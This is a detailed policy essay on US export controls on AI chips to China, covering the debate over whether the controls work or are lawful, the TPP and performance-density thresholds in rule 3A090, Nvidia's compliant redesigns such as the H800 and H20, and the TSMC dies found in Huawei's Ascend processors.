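Huang has wanted to sell more than officials would allow. He said in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but that the United States should offer China the most competitive chips it can, according to The Next Web. The government refused Nvidia's request to sell China chips from its Blackwell generation, the successor to the H200's, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company has since moved closer to the officials' position. On 30 November 2026, two weeks after it stopped shipping the H200 to China, it endorsed limits on chip exports to countries of concern, adjusted as technology advances, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Expands National Security And Export Control Compliance Programs* (2026).

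A limit that changes over time has to be tied to a benchmark. Lutnick said in 2025 that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. That formula is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, since China's allowance improves as Nvidia's chips do, even if Huawei has made no progress. In a letter to Lutnick that August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) instead proposed selling China only chips marginally better than the best it can make in commercial quantities, and capping its total computing power at 10% of America's. The committee thought that this would prolong China's dependence on American hardware while limiting its most advanced AI. The cap directly addresses the conflict over quantity, but BIS would have to estimate how much computing power China already has, including smuggled chips.

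Some officials also saw the chips as something to trade. Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China, according to Newsio (2025). Sacks said before the H200 decision that the United States would have to "reciprocate in some way" as long as it needed things from China. This is in tension with the argument from CUDA. The chips are useful in bargaining because the government can withhold them, but developers will commit to a platform only if they expect to be able to keep buying the chips.

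Others would sell China chips but keep restricting the equipment used to make them. The January 2026 rule fits this approach because it eased restrictions only on chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whom The Korea Times counts among the supporters of tighter controls generally, told senators in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial to the American lead. Those controls matter just as much to anyone who wants China to keep buying American chips, because Chinese companies will have less reason to buy them once Huawei can make good chips in large quantities.

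Toolmakers could argue that Huang's reasoning applies to them too, since a Chinese foundry that cannot buy American machines will help a Chinese supplier improve. But an H200 adds a fixed amount of computing power and eventually wears out, while an etching machine can help make new processors for years, reducing China's need to buy them from Nvidia.

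## The case that the controls defeat themselves or are illegitimate

Supporters of denial and supporters of conditional sales both want Washington to limit what China can buy. Opponents of the controls reject the policy itself, on two grounds. The practical objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and take revenue from the companies that obey them. The legal and political objection is that Washington is breaking trade rules or regulating trade outside its authority. These objections need different evidence, because whether a policy works is a separate question from whether it is lawful.

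### How a ban can build a competitor

In May 2026, Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch lithography company ASML, suggested that restrictions push China to develop its own alternatives. He compared China to a person put in a desert without food and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" (Sterling, *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*). He was arguing against tighter limits on the DUV machines that ASML still sells to China, which he said use technology from 2015. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue from China, so he has a commercial interest in opposing such limits.

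One argument is that the controls push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Beijing can subsidise local chips and tools, but chipmakers have reason to avoid a worse machine because it affects every chip they make with it. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this problem under Made in China 2025, the industrial programme Beijing launched in 2015. The programme greatly expanded the industry, but customers were slow to adopt the more advanced domestic chips and tools. According to the paper, the controls then galvanised both the government and the companies to localise.

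Under what economists call infant-industry protection, a government uses tariffs or quotas to keep foreign goods out while local makers improve. Its own companies pay more for worse products, and they usually complain. An American export ban shields Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition in the same way, but Beijing doesn't have to overrule its own companies to get the benefit.

Even the threat of a ban can push Chinese chipmakers toward domestic machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that a foreign machine prints a layer of a chip for $10 and a Chinese machine does it for $14. A chipmaker will choose the foreign one unless it expects Washington to cut off spare parts and servicing halfway through the machine's life. In that case, it must spread the purchase price over half as many layers. If that price makes up nearly all of the $10, each layer costs close to $20, and the Chinese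 machine is cheaper. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Centre, describes the same calculation in Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. She said Chinese firms already doubt that they can rely on Dutch technology in the long run. A later decision to allow sales would not necessarily restore that trust.

Buyers who would have preferred imports then pay for local development. In February 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency in chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Sales bring toolmakers income and also help them find faults, most of which appear only when a factory runs the machines all day. ASML overtook Nikon and Canon by steadily improving the speed and reliability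 of its DUV machines over two decades. A Chinese toolmaker without customers could not start that process. Van der Lugt said that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography", though the state-backed company she was discussing planned to make only five machines in 2026, while ASML shipped 131 comparable ones in 2025.

Meanwhile the companies that comply lose customers. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, accepts that the government should stop sales of advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, but calls cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". In its view the policy harms both national security and the economy. Early estimates of ASML's losses vary. *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026), from the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites one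 analyst who expected the proposed American restrictions to cost ASML a single-digit percentage of its sales.

Fouquet's own statements show a limit to the argument. In October 2024 he said that the existing restrictions left China "10 to 15 years behind" in advanced chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Sees US Pressure Building for More China Restrictions* (2024). Those restrictions included a complete ban on EUV machines, so by his account a strict control had held China back for years. The two statements are compatible if a ban works on machines China cannot soon copy and backfires on machines it nearly can. That would be a reason to choose targets carefully but would not justify abandoning the controls.

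The same pressure may be changing how Chinese developers build AI models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied language-model projects around four American policy events. Three were export controls and the fourth was the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project in the hours they assigned to China and by 0.012 in those assigned to the United States. The researchers think restrictions make open models, which anyone can download and run, more valuable to Chinese developers.

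The paper claims only an association, and its evidence would not support a stronger claim. It counts 18 of the day's 24 hours as "Chinese", so those hours probably include a good deal of European activity. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the last of the four events, in December 2024, and that release may have drawn in Chinese developers regardless of US policy.

### The Cold War comparison

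From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares CoCom with the present controls. CoCom's list of restricted goods tended to grow, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The article calls the current regime "similarly porous".

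Parts of this pattern have recurred. BIS extended its rules in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the Dutch government is resisting the next extension. But CoCom is better evidence that controls leak than that they create competitors. CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet Union for four decades, and the country never built a computer industry that could compete with the West's. Protected producers often stay inefficient because their customers cannot buy elsewhere.

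Opponents can answer that China, unlike the Soviet Union, has a huge commercial market with competing companies. Huawei sells AI chips against rivals such as Alibaba's chip unit, so a Chinese buyer who can't get Nvidia's processors still has a choice. Huawei also offers a closer precedent than CoCom. After American restrictions cut it off from parts of Google's Android system, it developed an open operating system, OpenHarmony, which Jin and colleagues cite as an example of a company reducing its dependence on a foreign platform. This precedent suggests that Chinese companies will try to replace what they lose, but it doesn't show that they will succeed in chipmaking, because building an EUV machine is harder than writing an operating system.

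### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

Anthropic answers the self-reliance argument by saying that Beijing's chip subsidies predate the 2022 controls, and the history mostly supports this. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a 2006 science and technology plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technologies. In 2014 the Chinese government created a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with about $20 billion. Made in China 2025 followed a year later with targets of 40% self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to Tiffert's timeline, published by the Hoover Institution. The government refinanced the fund with about $32 billion in 2019. In 2021 the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support.

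Only the first three of these steps clearly came before American pressure. BIS cut off ZTE in 2018 and listed Huawei in 2019, and Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry* describes those measures as exposing China's dependence on foreign chips. Anyone who argues the controls spurred China on can therefore count the 2019 and 2021 funding as a response to them.

The size of the fund is more useful evidence, and it favours the reply. In May 2024 Beijing announced a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). The second round was about 60% larger than the first, and the third about 50% larger than the second, so state funding grew after 2022 at roughly its earlier pace. But its target changed. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, the first two rounds concentrated on chip manufacturing, while analysts expected the third to focus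 on AI chips and high-end equipment because of the controls.

Access to foreign technology also helped China's industry grow. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* notes that Chinese chip designers used American software and had TSMC make their chips on the same production lines as Nvidia's. Without the controls, they would have kept both, so opponents cannot assume that an open market would have kept the Chinese industry small.

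The points above concern the Chinese state rather than the companies that buy chips. By CSIS's figures, domestic chips met about 30% of Chinese demand in 2025, far below the 70% target, after ten years of subsidies and three years of controls. That total includes many ordinary chips that the United States never restricted, so it doesn't measure how fast Chinese companies replaced the restricted ones. A better test would compare how fast they switched to domestic products in restricted and unrestricted categories. If the rates were the same, the controls did little to cause the change.

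Supporters of denial also dispute what the controls were for. FDD (2025) argues that they were meant to slow and degrade Chinese progress, and cites Huawei's weaker memory, chip-to-chip links and software. On this view, the policy can succeed even as China becomes more self-reliant, provided its substitutes stay worse for long enough. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* supports keeping the most advanced technology from China, but warns that restrictions alone are not enough when China has responded with an all-out effort to innovate at home.

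The controls defeat themselves only if the stronger Chinese industry they produce is eventually worth more to China than the computing power it loses in the meantime. Faster Chinese investment alone would not show this. If Chinese factories were still far behind after years with captive customers, that would be strong evidence against the objection. Rapid growth in the number and quality of Chinese AI chips would support it, especially if companies kept buying them when American ones were available. The objection also depends on when AI becomes decisive, as the denial camp's argument does.

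### Beijing's legal and political objection

The Chinese government objects to the controls whether or not they work. On 12 December 2022, its Commerce Ministry called them "a typical practice of trade protectionism", as Wang reports in *China files WTO suit against US over chip export controls*. The same day, China opened a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main treaties on international trade.

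The US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the provisions that China invoked. The central ones come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI generally forbids a member to restrict exports through quotas or licences, and Article I requires it to treat all members' trade equally. A licence requirement aimed at China, with a presumption of denial, appears to conflict with both. China also cited agreements on investment, patents and services.

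The American defence relies on Article XXI, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. In a February 2023 letter about the case, María Pagán, the US ambassador to the WTO, wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review" in its dispute system (Pagán 2023). WTO panels had rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and again in December 2022, over American steel tariffs. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. The US Trade Representative's office lists China's case as pending. China therefore has a serious legal argument but is unlikely to get a binding decision.

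Beijing's political complaint is that Washington uses security as a pretext. When BIS extended the controls to rented computing power in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for applying a country's law to conduct outside its territory. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

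Some supporters of the controls have made the charge of pretext easier to believe. The House Democrats cited economic competition alongside military modernisation, and Lutnick linked H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. If officials will trade a chip for magnets, it is harder to argue that withholding the chip is essential to security. Fouquet had already said in September 2024 that the national security case was "getting harder and harder" to make, van Gerven reports in *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”* (2024). Supporters can answer that governments often bargain over security, as they do in arms control, and that commercial AI chips have military uses. One way to judge the charge is to compare the limits BIS chose with the military uses it cites.

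Beijing's own conduct weakens its complaint about jurisdiction. In April 2026 it issued rules against foreign measures that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial (Xinhua, *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament that the countermeasures these rules allow could also be extraterritorial. Such inconsistency doesn't make the American controls lawful, but it suggests that Beijing's objection depends partly on which country is applying its law abroad.

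The controls also face legal doubts inside the United States, mostly about particular terms of the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, for example, notes that the constitutional ban on export taxes may limit the government's power to take a share of the revenue from licensed chip sales.

### Who decides what an ally may sell

Unlike Beijing, the Dutch government agrees with much of the American security case, but it objects to the MATCH Act. In Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), a written parliamentary exchange from May 2026, trade minister Sjoerdsma wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and has its own controls on them. But he held that each country is responsible for its own export law, and he opposed the bill because it could let Washington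 restrict Dutch exports if The Hague did not adopt matching rules.

Dutch policy follows European Union law, which, according to Sjoerdsma, names no target country and requires officials to judge each application on its merits. The MATCH Act would instead have allies deny export applications for China and several other countries by default. Sjoerdsma also warned that such broad measures could reduce Dutch companies' revenue and make trade and investment less predictable.

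International law usually bases a state's authority on its territory or its nationals. Washington also claims authority over the sale of a Dutch machine to a Chinese factory, even when neither buyer nor seller is American, because of the American technology in the machine. The United States answers that companies that build products with American technology accept conditions on its use, and that controls in one country achieve little if a supplier elsewhere can fill the order. The second argument is a reason to seek allied cooperation, but it does not establish a right to legislate when an ally refuses.

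The Dutch government's objection to American jurisdiction would disappear if the Dutch freely adopted the same restrictions, but Beijing's complaint would remain. Evidence that the controls work would not answer the Dutch objection, though it might persuade The Hague to tighten its own rules. The dispute over chipmaking machines will show whether Washington can get Dutch agreement or has to act without it.

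## Which chips are restricted, and how the line was drawn

BIS distinguishes advanced chips from ordinary ones using published performance thresholds, which an exporter can check against a chip's specifications without asking the agency. Chip designers can also use the thresholds to build products that fall just below them. Nvidia has done this twice, and both times the new chips were still useful for AI.

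### The October 2022 test

The first version of 3A090 set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. The first, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the number of bits accounts for the fact that a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scored differently at different precisions, the highest score counted.

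The second condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions across all its connections. This speed matters in large training runs, where processors lose time if they have to wait for one another's results. The condition also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes a second, so a seller could not avoid it with a software lock that the buyer might remove. Traffic to and from "volatile memories", a category that includes HBM, did not count.

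Both limits closely match Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links to other processors carry 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, was far above both limits. The licence requirement for these chips took effect for China on 21 October 2022, and BIS presumed denial for most applications.

### The A800 and H800

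A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia kept the processing speed the same and slowed the links. In China, the A800 replaced the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 replaced the H100 with links of 400 instead of 900. The H800's ordinary server connection adds another 128 gigabytes a second, for a total of 528, still under the limit.

The MIT study *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes these chips as basically identical to the versions sold elsewhere. Apart from the links, the main difference was that the H800 was slower at calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use and AI mostly doesn't.

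Slower links between chips don't slow down a model that fits on one chip, but they can considerably slow a training run across thousands. Programmers can recover some of the lost speed by sending less data between chips or by scheduling the transfers while the processors are calculating, as DeepSeek reportedly did with a few thousand H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips not covered by the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered. BIS therefore removed the condition on the transfer rate of a chip's links. In a reply to one commenter, the agency wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new text of 3A090 contains no such condition. A transfer rate remains only in 3A991, a separate entry for much weaker chips that does not carry the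 same restrictions on sales to China.

### The October 2023 formulas

BIS also replaced its measure of arithmetic. Commenters had complained that the 2022 text did not define an "operation" in a way the industry would recognise, so two engineers could arrive at different scores for one chip. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts a specific calculation:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

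MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate calculations the chip can do each second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

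To prevent sellers from choosing convenient figures, the rules also require the exporter to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims for "dense" data, at whichever precision gives the highest TPP. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which its chips reach only when half the values in the network are zero and the processor can skip them.

The second formula is new in 2023:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

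The area used to calculate density is in square millimetres and includes only logic dies with non-planar (raised) transistors, which foundries have used since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by attaching cheap silicon from an old production line.

Without a density limit, a buyer could avoid the TPP limit by buying a larger number of weaker chips. For example, a chip could have a TPP of 1,700 on a die of 200 square millimetres. Three of these would have a combined TPP of 5,100, more than one chip at the 4,800 limit, in 600 square millimetres of silicon. Each has a density of 8.5, so the 2023 rule restricts it even though its TPP is far below 4,800.

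The thresholds form two tiers. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter one, if it has:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It falls under 3A090.b if it has:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

The tiers overlap in places, and the stricter one then applies. For a data-centre chip the result is as follows.

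| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to under 3.2 | Density 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Under the thresholds in the table, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside the rule only if its die is larger than 750 square millimetres. That is close to the largest single die anyone can make, because lithography machines can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needs a density below 1.6, which means at least 1,500 square millimetres, or two very large dies. The practical limit for a single die is therefore a TPP of about 2,400.

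### Weaker chips, gaming chips and computers

Chips in the lower tier can go to China without a licence under the Notified Advanced Computing exception. It does not cover military buyers or military purposes. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the first shipment to Macau or a country in group D:5. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notice and can refuse use of the exception. In 2024 BIS explained in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* that a computer containing such a chip needs the same advance notice.

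BIS exempts chips from 3A090 if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under 3A090.a but can qualify for the NAC exception. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that this second group consisted of a few high-end gaming chips. Without the exemption below 4,800, a density limit meant for data-centre processors would also have caught many graphics cards.

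A computer that contains even one 3A090 chip falls under the matching entry for computers, 4A090. One commenter objected that this was too broad for civilian products. BIS replied that companies could otherwise escape the chip controls by installing the chips in larger goods. But 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, and BIS said it would not put a DNA sequencing machine, for example, in that category.

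### More countries

The 2022 rule applied to China, and BIS later added Macau. In 2023 BIS wrote that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in groups A:5 or A:6, which consist mainly of close American partners. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates.

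When reviewing license applications, BIS presumes denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in D:5. It presumes approval for the other countries on the list, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The headquarters condition also applies to buyers in countries that are not on the list. It has caused enough doubt that BIS issued guidance in 2026 to confirm that it still applied, Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz.

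### Four chips against the two tests

The H100's datasheet lists 989.5 trillion dense operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The datasheet figure already includes the formula's factor of 2. Dividing the TPP by the die area, 814 square millimetres, gives a performance density of 19.4. The H800 and H200 use the same processor at the same rated speed, so their scores are identical. The H20's die is the same size, but it does only 148 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

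| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other processors (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Caught | Caught by 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Not caught | Caught by 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not caught | Not caught |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Caught | Caught by 3A090.a |

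The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, at which its performance density would have put it in the lower tier, 3A090.b. It needed neither a licence nor a notice under 3A090. Nvidia achieved this by giving the chip as much silicon as an H100 but only 15% of its TPP. On a die half the size, the same TPP would have given a density of 5.8, and the chip would have fallen under 3A090.b.

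### What the H20 kept

Nvidia sharply cut the H20's computing power but gave it faster memory than the H100 and the full 900-gigabyte-per-second chip-to-chip links that it had removed from the H800. Neither formula in the 2023 test includes memory bandwidth, and the earlier limit on link speed no longer applied.

This combination is useful for running a model. With a model of 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, memory speed limits a single user to about 56 words a second on the H100 and about 67 on the H20. The arithmetic adds little time, since the H20 finishes the roughly 60 billion operations for each word in 0.4 milliseconds but takes 15 milliseconds to read the memory.

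The H20's advantage disappears when many users share each read of the model. Its arithmetic speed limits it to about 2,500 words a second across all users, compared with about 16,500 for the H100. Long prompts also need a lot of arithmetic before the first word appears. The H20 is therefore strong at running models for a moderate number of users at once, but much weaker than the H100 at training, where arithmetic is usually the main limit.

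In December 2024, BIS began to control HBM stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the control does not cover stacks already packaged with a processor. Because the chip limits omitted memory, a Chinese company that could no longer freely buy the stacks by themselves could still get them attached to an H20. That lasted until April 2025, when the government ordered Nvidia to get a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

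### How large a gap the rules create

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the gap the rules create between the best Nvidia chip on the American market and the best one the company could sell to restricted countries. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre processors from the mid-2000s to 2025, calculated each one's peak TPP, and used its die area and link speed to check it against the rules. For each year, they took the highest TPP among the exportable chips, carrying the earlier figure forward if later chips were weaker.

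The study compares the 2022 rule with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS later decided not to enforce. But the processor limits it lists for the Diffusion Rule are the ones BIS set in October 2023, so the results also apply to the October 2023 rule.

The strongest chip in the data is Nvidia's B300. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 3.54 times that of the best chip exportable under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times that of the best chip exportable under the later limits. If the H200 is counted as exportable, following Trump's announcement in December 2025, the ratio falls back to 3.54, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which the 2022 rule allowed. By this measure, approving the H200 undid all of the 2023 tightening, at least for buyers who could get a licence.

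The gap is smaller when measured per dollar. The B300 gives 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. These ratios don't measure the gap between the two countries' AI industries, which also depends on how many chips each country has. The researchers also assume that nobody smuggles better chips and that no company outside the controls sells a comparable one.

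The study is also limited because it judges the controls' effect by TPP, the same quantity that BIS regulates. The October 2023 rule kept China 23.6 times behind in TPP but only two times behind in memory bandwidth, where the B300 reaches about 8,000 gigabytes a second, twice the H20's speed. The TPP gap better reflects training, while the bandwidth gap better reflects running a model for a few users. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge that the controls leave out memory, which they consider particularly relevant to AI.

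The mismatch is likely to grow. In the study's data, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed increases about 11-fold in five years, and memory size and bandwidth less than threefold. A fixed TPP limit then leaves legal exports further behind the newest chips each year, as Sullivan wanted when he rejected the sliding scale. But TPP also becomes a poorer guide to how fast a chip runs a model, because processors spend more of their time waiting for memory.

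The researchers doubt that any such gap will last. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. This argument is based on economic history, not their chip data, which ends too early to show whether the gap persists.

### Designing chips to fit the rule

In both rounds Nvidia kept the features that the test did not limit, and in the second round it did so with more than one chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the H20, L20 and L2 as the strongest chips Nvidia could export under the later limits. By their published specifications, the L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.1, just below the 3.2 limit. The L2 has a density of 5.2, which would have put it in the lower tier, but its TPP of 1,544 is under the 1,600 floor.

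These redesigns were legal because the chips fell below the thresholds, and BIS said in 2023 that it wanted focused controls that would not impair civilian trade. The thresholds still had an effect, especially on the second redesign: the H800 kept all of the H100's rated speed in AI arithmetic, while the H20 kept 15%. Because the rule limited arithmetic speed, it restricted training far more than running finished models.

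The obvious fix is to add memory bandwidth to the criteria, and the government has started to do so. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Pillsbury. The test applies to how BIS reviews applications for chips that are already controlled, so it does not bring a chip like the H20 under 3A090.

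A memory limit in 3A090 itself could do that. A threshold of 2,000 gigabytes a second, for example, would catch the H20 and leave out Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, which reads its memory at about 1,800. The margin is narrow, so the next generation of gaming cards would probably need an exemption. Designers might also find ways around the limit. The January 2026 limit counts only traffic between the processor and separate memory chips. Some companies, such as the American firm Groq, have built processors that keep a model in memory on the die, and these could run models quickly with low measured bandwidth.

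The government can instead restrict products one at a time, as it did with the H20. Officials can then judge a chip as a whole, including features that no formula covers. But a manufacturer cannot know in advance whether it will be allowed to sell a design, and the order comes only after the chip is on the market. The H20 order came about 18 months after the rule the chip was designed to comply with.

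Running the same training and inference jobs on the H100, H800, H20 and other makers' chips would give better evidence about which measure to use, by showing which combination of published specifications best predicts the results. The resulting formula would then need testing on chips that weren't used to choose it. If adding memory bandwidth greatly improved the predictions, BIS would have a strong reason to include it in 3A090.

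Those tests would still use chips that companies designed without the new formula in mind. Before BIS publishes the rule, engineers could try to design the most useful chip that passes the formula, to find out how well it would work once companies design around it. BIS consulted a technical advisory committee on the 2023 formulas and could ask the committee to try this. However, the people best qualified to design such a chip mostly work for companies that would want to sell it.

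## Whether Chinese designers can have chips made abroad

Performance limits work well when the seller knows how fast its product is, as Nvidia does. A foundry such as TSMC makes wafers from a customer's design file, which describes the shapes to print in each layer. The foundry knows which process it used and how large each die is, but it may not know how fast the circuits will run, how many dies will share a package or who will buy the finished product.

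A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips could therefore design its own and order them from a foreign foundry, under a false description or through another company. The 2020 rule on Huawei and the footnote 4 listings of 2023 forbid foundries to fill such orders without a licence for the companies they name, but this helps only if the foundry knows who the customer is.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

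In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, Reuters reported. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. According to Reuters, TSMC had alerted the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

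CSIS estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei held all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated almost 3 million the following month. Neither figure comes from TSMC or the US government. The later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 to 3 million would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million of those processors if Huawei could also get the memory and packaging.

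The case weakens Amodei's argument that nobody can hide purchases of millions of chips. He assumed about $20,000 a chip, the price of a finished Nvidia processor. A foundry's customer pays only for dies, and the trade looks like ordinary business, so there is nothing to smuggle until the dies leave the foundry. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. At the usual maximum of twice the value of the sales, a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of about $500 million, half the amount Amodei thought a buyer could hide, or roughly $170 to $250 a die.

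The Commerce Department first responded in November 2024 with a letter ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 16 entities, including Sophgo, to the Entity List (14 in China and 2 in Singapore) and issued a rule for all foundries and packagers. The bureau did not name Sophgo or Huawei in that rule, but wrote that it had seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

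In May 2025, BIS also warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risks violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning could discourage foreign customers from buying Ascends, but it does little about dies that Huawei already holds and sells to Chinese buyers.

### Why the earlier warning sign failed

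BIS had tried to help foundries in October 2023 by adding to its list of "red flags", circumstances that oblige an exporter to investigate before it ships. Red Flag 19 covered any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, and any computer or component containing such a chip. A foundry that received an order for one had to ask who would use it, where and for what. If the answers did not resolve the red flag, the foundry had to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

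In the January 2025 rule BIS gave several reasons why this had not worked:

- A chip can exceed the performance limits with far fewer than 50 billion transistors, and the red flag gave foundries no guidance on those orders. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with the same performance per transistor would reach the 4,800 limit with about 24 billion.
- A customer can order a die just under the threshold and pay another company to put it into a package that exceeds the limits.
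- Contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the customer's design file, even when it does the packaging itself. If it can examine the file, it may still be unable to work out the chip's performance.

In each case the foundry had to rely on what the customer told it, so BIS looked for facts a foundry can check. It chose the node, which the foundry knows because it ran the process, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry can confirm with the packager.

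### The presumption

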